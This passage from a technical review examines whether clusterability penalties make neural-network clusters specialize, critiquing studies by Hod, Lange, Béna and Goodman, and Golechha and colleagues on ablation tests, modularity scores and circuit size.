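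In his thesis, Filan calls the absence of label-specific clusters a "negative result". He sees some tension between this result and the common view that neurons detect features people would recognize, since some of those features should matter more for some labels than for others. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Casper, Hod and colleagues, sums up the combined work more favourably, describing image classifiers as often highly clusterable and locally specialized. Both descriptions fit the data, because "locally specialized" here covers importance and visualization scores as well as labels. The statistics also pool clusters from every layer. Early layers detect edges and textures that nearly all classes share, so the pooled statistics could miss label specialization confined to the last few layers.

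### Coherence without labels

A high visualization score is only limited evidence that a cluster has a distinct job, because if the cluster consists of near copies of one neuron, any image that excites one excites them all. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy can't fully explain their results, because clusters based on correlated activity should pick up copies most easily but were not reliably more coherent than clusters based on weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, however, they were much more coherent. $F$ for the visualization score was 2.34 and 2.67 for the two divisions based on activity, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for those based on weights. This network was trained with dropout, which encourages neurons to duplicate one another.

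Their other argument is a comparison with versions of these networks trained without dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which should contain fewer copies. But the paper gives identical figures for the removal tests and the visualization tests on those versions, so at least one set must be a mistake. It is therefore unclear how much of the coherence comes from copies.

In the paper's appendix, Hod and colleagues illustrate what a cluster could be doing, using fully connected networks trained on the version of the "halves" task that requires adding the two digits. They clustered the first layer and mapped how strongly each cluster's activity correlated with each pixel. Almost every cluster correlated more strongly with the pixels of one digit, either the left or the right, and the difference was much larger than for random groups. This is the input specialization that the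 task was designed to encourage, although the correlations don't show what would fail if a cluster were removed.

A test by label would miss this division, just as it would miss the colour and shape clusters in the first section. If one cluster processed only the left digit and another only the right, removing either should reduce accuracy to about 10 percent for every label, because all ten answers are equally likely when only one digit is known. The similar results across labels in ordinary classifiers are therefore evidence only against specialization by label.

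### Similar inputs, different effects

The visualization score depends on what activates a group of neurons, and the gap between labels depends on how the group affects the output. Lange and colleagues grouped neurons in both ways. They call a similarity measure "upstream" if it compares how two neurons respond to the input, and "downstream" if it compares how they affect the output.

They use two measures of each kind. One upstream measure compares the neurons' sensitivity to the input. Let $x_p$ be the brightness of pixel $p$ and $h_i$ the activity of neuron $i$. Over $K$ images, the similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

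$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

with the derivatives taken at image $k$. It is high if changing the same pixels affects both neurons. The corresponding downstream measure replaces the pixels with the network's outputs $y_o$, one score for each label:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|.$$

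This is high if changing either neuron affects the same label scores. (The other upstream measure is the covariance of the neurons' activity, and the other downstream measure uses second derivatives of the loss.)

A network that receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their sum and their difference shows how the two can disagree. Suppose it has four hidden neurons, which for simplicity can take negative values:

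$$h_1=a,\quad h_2=a,\quad h_3=b,\quad h_4=-b,$$

$$y_{\text{sum}}=h_1+h_3,\quad y_{\text{difference}}=h_2+h_4.$$

Neurons 1 and 2 read the same input but contribute to different outputs, so their $S^{\text{in}}$ is 1 and their $S^{\text{out}}$ is 0. For neurons 1 and 3, these values are reversed. Clustering by $S^{\text{in}}$ therefore groups neurons 1 and 2, which read $a$, and neurons 3 and 4, which read $b$. Clustering by $S^{\text{out}}$ groups neurons 1 and 3, which contribute to the sum, and neurons 2 and 4, which contribute to the difference.

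Both divisions are meaningful, but an OFF test scored by output reveals only one of them. Removing neurons 1 and 3 makes the sum wrong but leaves the difference intact, and removing neurons 2 and 4 does the reverse, so the test shows a double dissociation. Removing neurons 1 and 2 makes both outputs wrong, as does removing neurons 3 and 4. Detecting the distinct function of neurons 1 and 2 requires varying the inputs separately. With those neurons off, the outputs still respond correctly to changes in $b$ but no longer respond to $a$.

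The two divisions have the same n-cut if we count the inputs and outputs as points in the graph. The network then has eight connections, each of weight 1. One division keeps each input's pair of hidden neurons together and puts one output on each side. The other keeps each output's pair together and puts one input on each side. In both cases two connections cross the boundary and each side has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is $2/8+2/8=0.5$. An algorithm that selects divisions only by low n-cut could return either one.

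Anyone claiming that clusters specialize has to specify whether they divide inputs, labels or intermediate computations, and has to vary that same thing in the test. Finding that a cluster's neurons respond to similar images supports a claim about inputs, but a claim about labels or other outputs needs evidence of what changes when the cluster is removed or altered.

### How far the two kinds of cluster agree

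Lange and colleagues compared the two kinds of clustering in networks trained on MNIST. For the main experiment, they trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, nine for each of 30 settings of dropout, weight decay or an L1 penalty. They discarded the 21 networks with accuracy below 80 percent. Two smaller experiments used wider layers of 256 neurons and a deeper network with five layers of 64.

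For each layer and each similarity measure, an algorithm looked for the division into clusters with the highest modularity, $Q$. $Q$ is the share of all similarity that lies within clusters, minus the share expected if neurons were paired at random in proportion to their total similarity to others. Putting every neuron in one cluster gives $Q=0$, and two equal clusters with no similarity between them give $Q=0.5$. The algorithm also chose the number of clusters, rarely more than six for a layer of 64 neurons.

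In Lange and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised $Q$ far more than weight decay or the L1 penalty did, especially for the upstream measures. They had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster became much more alike. They conclude that dropout turns the neurons in each cluster into near copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is switched off. In the wider networks, dropout's effect was much weaker relative to that of the other penalties. They suggest dropout's effect may also explain why Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights in networks trained with dropout.

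These copies lie within a cluster, so they don't imply that different clusters do the same thing. A layer could have one set of near-identical neurons for each of several functions. But $Q$ can rise sharply without any new division of labour, and Lange and colleagues say that the increase has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

They then compared the clusters, using a score that is near 0 for unrelated divisions of the same layer and near 1 when one division largely predicts the other. The upstream measures generally agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The wider and deeper networks showed the same pattern. Low agreement would mean little if two quite different divisions might suit the same similarities almost equally well, so Lange and colleagues applied the clusters from one measure to the similarities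 from another and recalculated $Q$. The pattern largely remained.

Upstream and downstream clusters agreed slightly more in trained networks than in untrained ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures existed before training, so those clusters may partly reflect the random starting weights. Strong L1 penalties produced moderate agreement between upstream and downstream clusters, but only for some versions of the downstream measures.

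This helps explain why Hod and colleagues found clusters that were coherent by input but not by label. For example, a group of neurons that responds consistently to a horizontal stroke near the top of the image could provide evidence for 5 and 7 and against several other digits. But the two studies formed their clusters differently: Hod and colleagues' weight-based clusters depend on both incoming and outgoing connections, so they need not match either the upstream or the downstream clusters of Lange and colleagues.

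MNIST may also exaggerate the disagreement. Lange and colleagues doubt that digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution, and they think the two kinds of cluster might agree better in larger networks trained on more structured tasks. They tested only small fully connected networks on digits. Hod and colleagues included ImageNet networks, but they too tested only image classifiers. The problem of inferring function from shared activity also occurs in language models. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, found a group of components in one language model that were active together but whose removal did not harm its predictions.

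### What changes with a penalty

Neither study trained networks with a clusterability penalty, and a penalty could change how the clusters' inputs relate to their outputs. If it separated the network completely from the pixels to the label scores, each cluster could use only its own pixels and affect only its own labels, so the upstream and downstream divisions would match. The network for sums and differences can't be separated in this way, because both outputs need both inputs. Most image classifiers have the same problem, since any part of the picture may matter for any label. If the penalty doesn't apply to the first or last layer, clusters can share inputs or outputs, and the two divisions can still differ.

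Some evidence suggests that separating parts of a network encourages neurons with related functions to group together. *Branch Specialization* describes networks in which designers split some layers into parallel branches and related features collected in the same branch. It also presents evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches, so the branches may partly reveal a structure that would have formed anyway.

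Lange and colleagues considered training networks to maximize their own modularity score, but expected this to reinforce accidental similarities between neurons early in training. Rewarding these similarities would make the neurons more alike, so the clustering algorithm would be more likely to keep them in the same cluster. The clusters could then become more distinct throughout training without ever corresponding to useful parts of the task. Lange and colleagues suggest letting neurons belong partly to several clusters at first, so that accidental groupings don't become permanent.

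## 2021 to 2025: how complete the separation has to be

A clusterability penalty rarely removes all the weight between clusters, so it matters how much can remain before the clusters stop specializing. Béna and Goodman studied this in small networks without a penalty, setting the number of connections between clusters directly. They first reported the experiment in 2021 as *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. For the final paper, in 2025, they made the networks smaller, replaced two of the three measures and tested many more conditions.

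### A task that needs one bit

The network has two clusters of $n$ recurrent neurons each, which Béna and Goodman call modules. In 2021, $n$ was 100. Every neuron connects to every neuron in its own module. Between the modules, only a share $p$ of the $n^2$ possible connections in each direction exists.

Each module receives a different handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the answer is the first digit, and otherwise it is the second. For a 4 and a 7, the answer is 7. The module that receives the 7 can recognize it alone and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is even or odd. (The 2025 paper's formula swaps the two cases of this rule, but its worked example doesn't, and its networks learn both versions.)

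This setup strongly favors specialization because the subtasks are known in advance, each has its own input, and they need almost no communication. In the main 2025 design, each module also has its own readout, which scores the ten digits, and the answer comes from the module with the highest single score.

### Three measures of specialization

In 2021, Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They froze the trained network and retrained a readout, fed through a narrow bottleneck, to see how well each digit could be identified from each module's output. They also used masks, as Csordás and colleagues had done, to find the weights needed for each digit, and checked which module those weights were in. And they held one digit constant, changed the other, and measured how similar a module's activity stayed.

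The 2025 paper keeps the correlation measure and replaces the other two. In "probing", a new network learns to identify one of the digits from a single module's activity. In "ablation", a new readout learns to identify the digits from both modules together, and the experimenters then blank out one module. The OFF test, by contrast, keeps the network's own readout. Probing and ablation show where information about a digit is available, but the network may not use all of it.

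All three measures feed into one index. Let $M(m,k)$ be the result for module $m$ and digit $k$, and $b$ the value it would have if the two were unrelated (0.1 for accuracy on ten digits). Then

$$\bar M(m,k)=\frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b},\qquad F_m=\bar M(m,1)-\bar M(m,2),\qquad F=\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{2}.$$

If each module reveals only its own digit, then $F_1=1$, $F_2=-1$ and the index $F$ is 1. If both modules reveal both digits, $F$ is 0. If one module reveals both digits and the other only its own, $F$ is 0.5.

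Under probing, the ideal solution scores slightly below 1. If a module's only information about the other digit is that it is even, a probe can identify that digit correctly one time in five, which gives $\bar M=(0.2-0.1)/0.9=0.11$. The index is then 0.89, even though the modules have exchanged only the necessary bit.

### Where specialization appears

To describe the separation, Béna and Goodman use the modularity $Q$, here applied to connections that either exist or don't. There are $n^2$ connections within each module and $pn^2$ in each direction between them, so the total is $2n^2(1+p)$. The share inside modules is

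$$\frac{2n^2}{2n^2(1+p)}=\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

Rewiring the network at random, with the same number of connections per neuron, would leave half of them inside modules. Subtracting that half gives

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

$Q$ is 0 if every crossing connection exists and approaches 0.5 as they disappear.

| $p$ | Crossing connections each way, $n=100$ | Share inside modules | $Q$ | Specialization in 2021 |
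|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 0.18 | 1,765 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.11 | 1,111 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Begins to rise on one measure |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | Begins to rise on the other two |

When 85 percent of a network's connections were inside modules, the modules hardly specialized. On two of the three measures, specialization appeared only when the share reached about 99 percent.

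The rise looks especially abrupt on this scale because $Q$ barely changes near its maximum. Halving the crossing connections from 100 to 50 raises $Q$ only from 0.490 to 0.495. The relationship is easier to see when Béna and Goodman plot the later results against the logarithm of $p$. The value 0.49 is best read as a rough point on a curve, since nothing suggests that networks behave in distinctly different ways above and below it.

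The penalized digit classifiers from 2021 were much less separated. After pruning, about 54 percent of the average cluster's weight stayed inside it, compared with 8 percent for twelve random clusters. That is halfway from chance to full separation, which in the two-module network would be a $Q$ of 0.25. The comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to expect that separation alone made those classifiers specialize.

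The final experiments used modules of 25 neurons, which could solve the task with little capacity to spare. Specialization was again weak even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose steeply only as $Q$ neared its maximum. All three measures showed the same trend.

The most separated networks, those with very sparse communication between modules, were right only about 60 percent of the time, according to the supplement. A network could reach that accuracy without any communication by always naming the second digit, which is correct when one digit is even and the other odd (half of all cases) and when the two digits are equal (another tenth). The modules in these networks may therefore have been specialized partly because they had failed to cooperate. As Béna and Goodman added connections, accuracy rose and specialization fell.

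### Connections and squared weights

The threshold of 0.99 is a share of connections. The clusterability score $C$ is a share of squared weight, and the two can differ greatly. Consider two ways to join modules of 100 neurons in which every internal weight has size 1:

- Each neuron receives one connection of size 1 from the other module.
- Each neuron receives 100 connections of size 0.1 from the other module.

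In both cases, the squared weights of a neuron's incoming connections add up to 100 from inside its module and 1 from outside, so $C$ is 0.99. The share of connections inside modules is 0.99 in the first case but only 0.50 in the second. If the activations of the sending neurons outside the module all rise by one unit, the signal from outside rises by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. Many weak connections from outside can therefore have more influence than fewer, stronger ones at the same $C$.

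Training with a penalty could produce either arrangement, or a few unusually strong crossing connections among many near zero. The 0.99 that Golechha, Cope and Schoots reached with the enmeshment loss in 2024 is also a share of weight, so it isn't enough to determine whether their networks reached the degree of separation at which specialization began here. That would require knowing how the remaining weight was distributed and how much the clusters communicated through it.

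### Why a narrow channel can carry so much

With 100 neurons per module and $p=0.01$, there are still 100 connections in each direction. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so four connections that were either on or off could transmit the answer in a single time step. Even one connection might be enough, because a neuron's output can take many values and the networks run for several time steps. A module can therefore receive all the relevant information about the other digit even when the connections between modules are very sparse.

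A single connection between modules can also indirectly link neurons it doesn't join. Suppose neuron $a$ in one module connects to neuron $b$ in the other. Any neuron in the first module can influence $a$, which influences $b$, which influences every neuron in the second module. After three steps, this one connection has linked all 10,000 pairs of neurons across the two modules. However, all of this influence has to pass through the output of $a$, which limits how much information gets across but not which neurons it can reach.

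In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) similarly argue that a few strong connections in a recurrent network can support many indirect routes, so sparse weights don't guarantee sparse communication. They estimate each input's influence on each output by multiplying the weights along each route between them, then adding up the results for routes of different lengths.

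In one of their tasks, the network had to average noisy readings within each of four groups of inputs, and the best solution keeps the groups apart. The recurrent weights showed no blocks matching these groups, and their correlation with the best solution was only 0.24, compared with 0.99 for the summed routes. These networks kept the groups separate even though their recurrent weights didn't look separated, the reverse of the mismatch in Béna and Goodman's networks. In both cases, the direct weights were a poor guide to which information reached which part.

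Once a channel exists, the loss also does not penalize a module for sending the whole digit instead of the one necessary bit. A module that has information about both digits can then answer every question by itself. Béna and Goodman found that better-connected networks tended to rely on one module for their decisions. They point out that this could be called a different kind of specialization, in which one module decides and the other provides context, but their measures test for a division by digit.

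Crossing connections also affect training. In the design with separate readouts, only the module that produces the answer is corrected directly by the loss. The other module learns through the crossing connections, so removing them reduces both how much information the modules can exchange and how well they can learn what to send. This may be why the sparsest networks did so poorly on a task that in principle needs one bit. Training them with a richer signal and the same connections would help show whether the limit was the exchange of information or the learning.

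### Small modules, distinct inputs and timing

In the 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman then examined what else determines specialization, mostly using the probing measure. They varied the size of the modules, the number of crossing connections, the arrangement of inputs and outputs, and how often the two digits were the same.

Limiting resources generally increased specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the main factor was the number of connections between modules, because they were the only source of information about the other digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a single module became too small to recognize both digits.

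Image classifiers often resemble the second design, because any cluster may be able to use the whole image. A penalty that only reduces crossing weight doesn't make the clusters smaller, so whether they specialize or become copies may depend on layer width, which is set independently of the penalty.

Modules also specialized more when they fed a common readout than when they competed to give the answer, and more when their output had to pass through an extra layer of only five neurons. Béna and Goodman suggest that such a narrow layer leaves less computation to the readout, so the modules have to do more of it.

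Separable inputs also helped. When the two digits were usually equal, specialization disappeared, because recognizing one digit already revealed most of what there was to know about the other. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters drawn from two different sets instead of digits from the same set. Learning to recognize one set of letters helps less with the other, so duplicating the work costs more. (A later section compares this with evidence from other kinds of tasks.)

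Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single example. In networks with many crossing connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed at the lower level. With noisy inputs, made by mixing each picture with parts of others at every step, specialization kept falling. Each step brought new information about the digits, so continued communication between the modules was useful.

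In another test, the digits appeared at random times. A module whose own digit had not yet arrived began to represent the other module's digit, then switched when its own appeared. The same module with the same weights could seem specialized in either digit, or in neither, depending on when someone measured it. Measuring only at the final step would miss an early stage when the modules divided the work.

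### How far the two-digit task generalizes

The experiment is strong evidence that moderate separation doesn't guarantee specialization, because the task was so favourable to specialization. The exact threshold is much less likely to apply to other tasks. A digit takes few connections to transmit. If each module had to process a detailed scene and send the result to the other, 100 connections might carry only a small part of it, and the modules could stay distinct with far more connections between them. A task that required extensive exchange could make specialization harder to reach, because networks would fail at the task before reaching the separation at which these modules specialized.

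Béna and Goodman warn that such a simple set-up might prevent specialization from emerging. They also looked only at the two modules they had built, so they could have missed specialized groups of neurons spread across both. The kind of neuron may also matter. Saha and colleagues note that networks with smooth, saturating neurons, like those in the 2021 modules, tend to mix several features in each neuron. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* that a general penalty on weights produced task-selective groups of weights without any preset modules, including in a task with pairs of digit images.

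Near-complete separation isn't always necessary either. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti divided a recurrent network into two fixed halves and penalized the information shared between the halves' activity, without restricting the weights between them. The network had to remember two independent on/off states. Networks trained with the penalty averaged 0.62 on a 0-to-1 index of how strongly each half's activity followed a different state, compared with 0.07 for networks trained without it.

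Their $Q$, calculated from weight sizes, averaged only 0.11. If the halves had equal total weight, about 61 percent of the weight would lie inside them, far below the range in which Béna and Goodman's modules began to specialize. On a second task, separating two mixed signals, removing a general penalty on large weights lowered $Q$ from 0.088 to 0.013 but hardly changed the division of work (0.49 against 0.46). The tasks differ in an important way, since remembering two independent states requires no exchange, and the evidence here comes from correlations instead of removal tests. Even so, the results suggest that weights can cross between clusters without carrying much shared information.

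In 10 of the 20 runs on the memory task, the weights also didn't form clear modules, which is not visible in the averages. Tomoda and colleagues show one of these runs, in which one half of the network did nearly all the computation for both states while the other produced mostly noise. An idle half shares no information with a working one, so the penalty was low even though the network had not divided the task.

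## 2024: the report that clusters divide the image labels

In September 2024, Golechha and colleagues switched off clusters in image classifiers, a test that Filan and colleagues never ran on the clusters their own penalty produced. Golechha and colleagues used a different penalty, which left almost no connections between clusters. They concluded that individual clusters specialize in particular labels, but they withdrew the paper in July 2025 because some of its interpretations were incorrect.

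### The enmeshment loss

The penalty, called enmeshment loss, is based on the share of a layer's weight that lies inside clusters:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}}.$$

Despite the name, a high $E$ means that the clusters are well separated. The paper's formula for the total loss adds $\lambda$ times the enmeshment loss to the usual loss. If the enmeshment loss were simply $E$, training would favor connections between clusters. The networks reached a score of 0.99, so the code must have rewarded a high $E$.

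The formula can also give misleading values when weights are negative. In the eight-neuron matrix from the first section, the weights within clusters add up to 12 and the crossing weights to 8, so $E=12/20=0.6$. If half of the crossing weights were −1 instead of 1, the crossing weights would sum to 0 and $E$ would be 1, although all eight crossing connections would be as strong as before. If all eight were −1, $E$ would be $12/4=3$, but a share cannot exceed 1. The squared version, $C$, is 0.9 in all three cases.

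In February 2025, Golechha and colleagues restated the work with squared weights, explaining that squared terms can't cancel out and that squaring penalizes large weights more. The 2024 code probably didn't use raw weights either, because its clustering step takes square roots of sums of weights, which would fail if a sum were negative. If the code used absolute values, a score of 0.99 means that 1 percent of the layer's total absolute weight crossed between clusters. If it used squares, that share could have been considerably larger.

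### Two small classifiers with four clusters

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network started with 16 small filters that scan the picture, followed by fully connected layers of 64 neurons. Both networks used $\lambda = 20$.

Golechha and colleagues first trained each network for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) without the penalty, so that important connections could form. Next, they used spectral clustering to divide the neurons on both sides of a layer into four groups, based on the weights between them. They then trained each network for ten more epochs with the penalty. They report that the resulting networks performed about as well as the originals.

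In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, about 1.5 percent of the network's 271,424. Nearly all the others are in the layer that takes the filtered image as input, where every neuron can use the whole image. After the clustered layer, every cluster can affect every label. The clusters are therefore separate for only one step of the computation, and neither their input nor their output connections favor assigning trucks to one cluster and ships to another.

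For the 2025 restatement, Golechha and colleagues replaced spectral clustering with arbitrary equal blocks, because starting from better clusters had given no lasting advantage. In most experiments they also dropped the initial epoch of training without the penalty, because they had found that its length made no difference. (The text now gives $\lambda$ as 40, but the table of settings still lists 20.) In the 2024 procedure, the cluster boundaries could have followed something the network learned in that first epoch, but probably not closely, since the clusters that spectral clustering finds in ordinary networks are not far above chance.

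### Deer, trucks and ships

Golechha and colleagues ran the ON and OFF tests on both networks. With four clusters and ten labels, each test gives 40 accuracies per network. Some clusters still classified certain labels well when all the other clusters were turned off, and Golechha and colleagues described these clusters as having learned "near-complete circuits" for those labels. They described the MNIST clusters the same way, with digits as the labels.

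The CIFAR-10 examples are cluster 3 for deer, cluster 1 for trucks and cluster 0 for ships. Cluster 1 was both sufficient and necessary for trucks.

In the restatement, they also speculated about what the labels handled by one cluster have in common. Cluster 0 mainly predicted ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, and all three have a "pointy front-end". If the cluster detects this shape, it would be performing a nameable subtask that several labels share. But ships, airplanes and birds also often appear against blue water or sky, so the cluster may be detecting the background instead. Testing it on ships against a brown background, or on blunt objects against a blue one, would help separate these explanations.

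### Uneven accuracy without specialization

The 2024 paper didn't show the same tests on an unpenalized network or on random groups of neurons. When Golechha and colleagues added an unpenalized CIFAR-10 network in 2025, its clusters also favored particular labels. Such a comparison matters because some unevenness is certain. Barring ties, one of the four clusters has to be the best at each label, and at least one cluster has to be the best at three or more. If chance alone decided which cluster was best at each label, the probability that every cluster would be best at something is

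$$1-4\left(\tfrac34\right)^{10}+6\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}-4\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}\approx 0.78.$$

So a figure would usually show each cluster with its own label even if the clusters didn't really specialize.

This calculation ignores the size of the best cluster's lead, and the claim of specialization rests on large differences. However, a biased output can also produce large differences. Accuracy on ships counts only pictures of ships, so a cluster that outputs "ship" for every picture scores 100 percent on ships and zero on every other label. Suppose each of the four clusters, when it is the only one left on, always outputs the same label, and that this label is picked at random from the ten. The probability that all four labels differ is $0.9\times0.8\times0.7\approx0.50$. In about half of such networks, the ON test would show four clusters that each score 100 percent on a different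 label, although their outputs don't depend on the picture.

A cluster with a constant effect can also seem necessary. Suppose cluster 1 adds 5 to the score for "truck" on every picture. The other three clusters together subtract 5 from that score on every picture and add 4 to the score for the correct label. The two constants cancel, so the complete network is always right.

| Clusters on | "Truck" score on a truck picture | Other scores on a truck picture | Accuracy on trucks | Accuracy on other labels |
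|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Only cluster 1 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All except cluster 1 | −1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Cluster 1 is the truck cluster by both tests, even though it can't recognize a truck and all the information about trucks is in the other three clusters.

Real clusters probably have some constant effect of this kind. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has a positive average output unless it is always off. Each cluster therefore raises some label scores and lowers others on average, and setting it to zero removes this effect along with any information it contributes about the particular picture. The settings Golechha and colleagues list include no bias terms, so any constant part of the label scores has to come from the neurons' average activity.

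Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, showed how strong this effect can be in untrained networks. They gave pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 to networks with this type of neuron and max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region. Most of these networks put nearly all the pictures in one class. With a different type of neuron and average pooling, the networks usually split the pictures about evenly. This result supports the explanation only by analogy, because Francazi and colleagues didn't switch off parts of trained networks.

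One could test for a constant effect by replacing a cluster's outputs with their averages over many pictures instead of with zero. In the example, accuracy would stay at 100 percent for every label, which would show that cluster 1 contributes nothing specific to trucks. One could also leave only one cluster on and count how often the network labels pictures of other things as trucks. Trucks make up a tenth of the images, so if the network labeled 40 percent of all images as trucks, at least three quarters of those labels would be wrong.

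Strong label preferences also appear in networks trained without a clusterability penalty. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network of this kind on MNIST and removed the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer one at a time. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 points on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 points on the rest. Removing another mainly harmed accuracy on the digit 1. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, as would happen if that neuron had been lowering the network's score for 5.

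These were single neurons, and the preferences of 16 neurons in a block would partly cancel out, so we can't infer from this comparison how uneven a typical quarter of a layer would be. But a label-specific drop in the OFF test can occur without a penalty. Meyes and colleagues also trained 20 more networks and found that the digits that depended most on particular neurons varied between networks.

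### Training images and single networks

Golechha and colleagues state that the clustered CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy above 95 percent on every label, without specifying whether this is on training images or new ones. It is almost certainly on training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested several larger networks on CIFAR-10:

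| Network | Weights | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 82–89% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8–100% | 76–81% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52–53% |

The ranges cover training with and without techniques meant to improve accuracy on new images. A network with one convolutional layer and about 270,000 weights is very unlikely to beat all of these on new images, and even less likely to exceed 95 percent accuracy on the hardest label.

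If the ON and OFF accuracies also come from training images, they may partly reflect where the network stored memorized labels for those images. Zhang and colleagues found that networks like these can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly even when the labels are random, and then do no better than chance on new images. A cluster could therefore score well on training images of trucks without having learned what trucks look like in general. Repeating the tests on new images would show whether the accuracies depend on memorization.

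Golechha and colleagues also don't say how many networks they trained. They describe the results as coming from a single model for each dataset, so a network trained from a different random initialization might have spread trucks over all four clusters.

The tests show that this network's four clusters weren't complete copies of one another, because accuracy on trucks collapsed without cluster 1. Switching off that cluster would have stopped the network from answering "truck", whether the cluster recognizes trucks or only raises their score. The experiment also shows that a small classifier can fit its images with one layer almost entirely split into four separate parts.

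### Smaller circuits

Golechha and colleagues also measured how much of the network each label needs. For each label, they repeatedly removed weights that contributed little to performance on it, and called the share of weights that remained the effective circuit size (ECS). They measured ECS in networks trained with and without the penalty, so it had a control from the start, unlike the ON and OFF tests of 2024.

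| Dataset | Average excess in unpenalized network | Smallest excess for a label | Largest excess for a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.25% | 33.3% | 90.0% |
| MNIST | 37.5% | 8.3% | 67.7% |

The excess is how much larger a label's circuit was in the unpenalized network than in the penalized one. Relative to the unpenalized network, the penalized CIFAR-10 network's circuits were about 37 percent smaller on average. The circuits were small in both kinds of network, at most about 1 percent of all weights for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 percent for MNIST.

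The penalized network had the smaller circuit for all 20 labels, but this is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because the ten labels of each dataset share the same pair of networks. The averages are also less precise than they look. The ten CIFAR-10 percentages all equal ratios of small whole numbers, such as 1/3, 6/7, 5/9 and 3/7, which suggests that Golechha and colleagues rounded the circuit sizes before comparing them.

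The 2025 paper reports the same ten CIFAR-10 percentages as the 2024 paper, although it describes a different penalty formula and clustering step. Newly trained networks would be very unlikely to produce ten identical values. Either the figures come from the 2024 networks, or the 2024 experiments already used the method described in 2025. Either way, the second paper doesn't independently replicate the result.

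The meaning of the ECS also depends on which images the pruning used. If performance on "truck" meant accuracy on trucks alone, a circuit could pass by always answering "truck", which takes only a few weights. The ECS would then measure how few weights a network needs to give a fixed answer. Golechha and colleagues list loss and accuracy as the pruning criteria but don't say whether they included images with other labels. Including them would force the circuit to distinguish trucks from the other classes.

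Even if the circuits do recognize their labels, their size is weak evidence of how the clusters divide the work, since circuits can shrink just because each neuron takes input from fewer others. The 2024 abstract describes the circuits for different labels as disjoint, but ECS counts the weights in each circuit and doesn't measure overlap between circuits. The circuits for trucks and ships could both be small and still share most of their weights. Counting the weights shared by two labels' circuits would have directly tested the claim that they are disjoint.

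## 2025: language models, duplicated work and the withdrawn claim

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty to a small network that does arithmetic and to language models. In the February version, they argued that penalized networks learn smaller circuits and that these circuits are different and disjoint. In July they revised the paper and retitled it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They kept the result about smaller circuits but concluded that the clusters were no more specialized than those of ordinary networks.

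### Addition on a circle

The arithmetic task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. It was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 ordered pairs. The network is a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, turn each input symbol into a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention moves information between input positions, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later parts of the network use as input.

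Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how an ordinary transformer solves this task. It places the numbers on a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The network combines the two angles using the identity

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b))=\cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b)-\sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

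and its sine counterpart. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only $k=1$, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. At $k=10$, the same wrong answer scores 0.85. The network uses a few frequencies, so a wrong answer that scores well at one usually scores worse at another.

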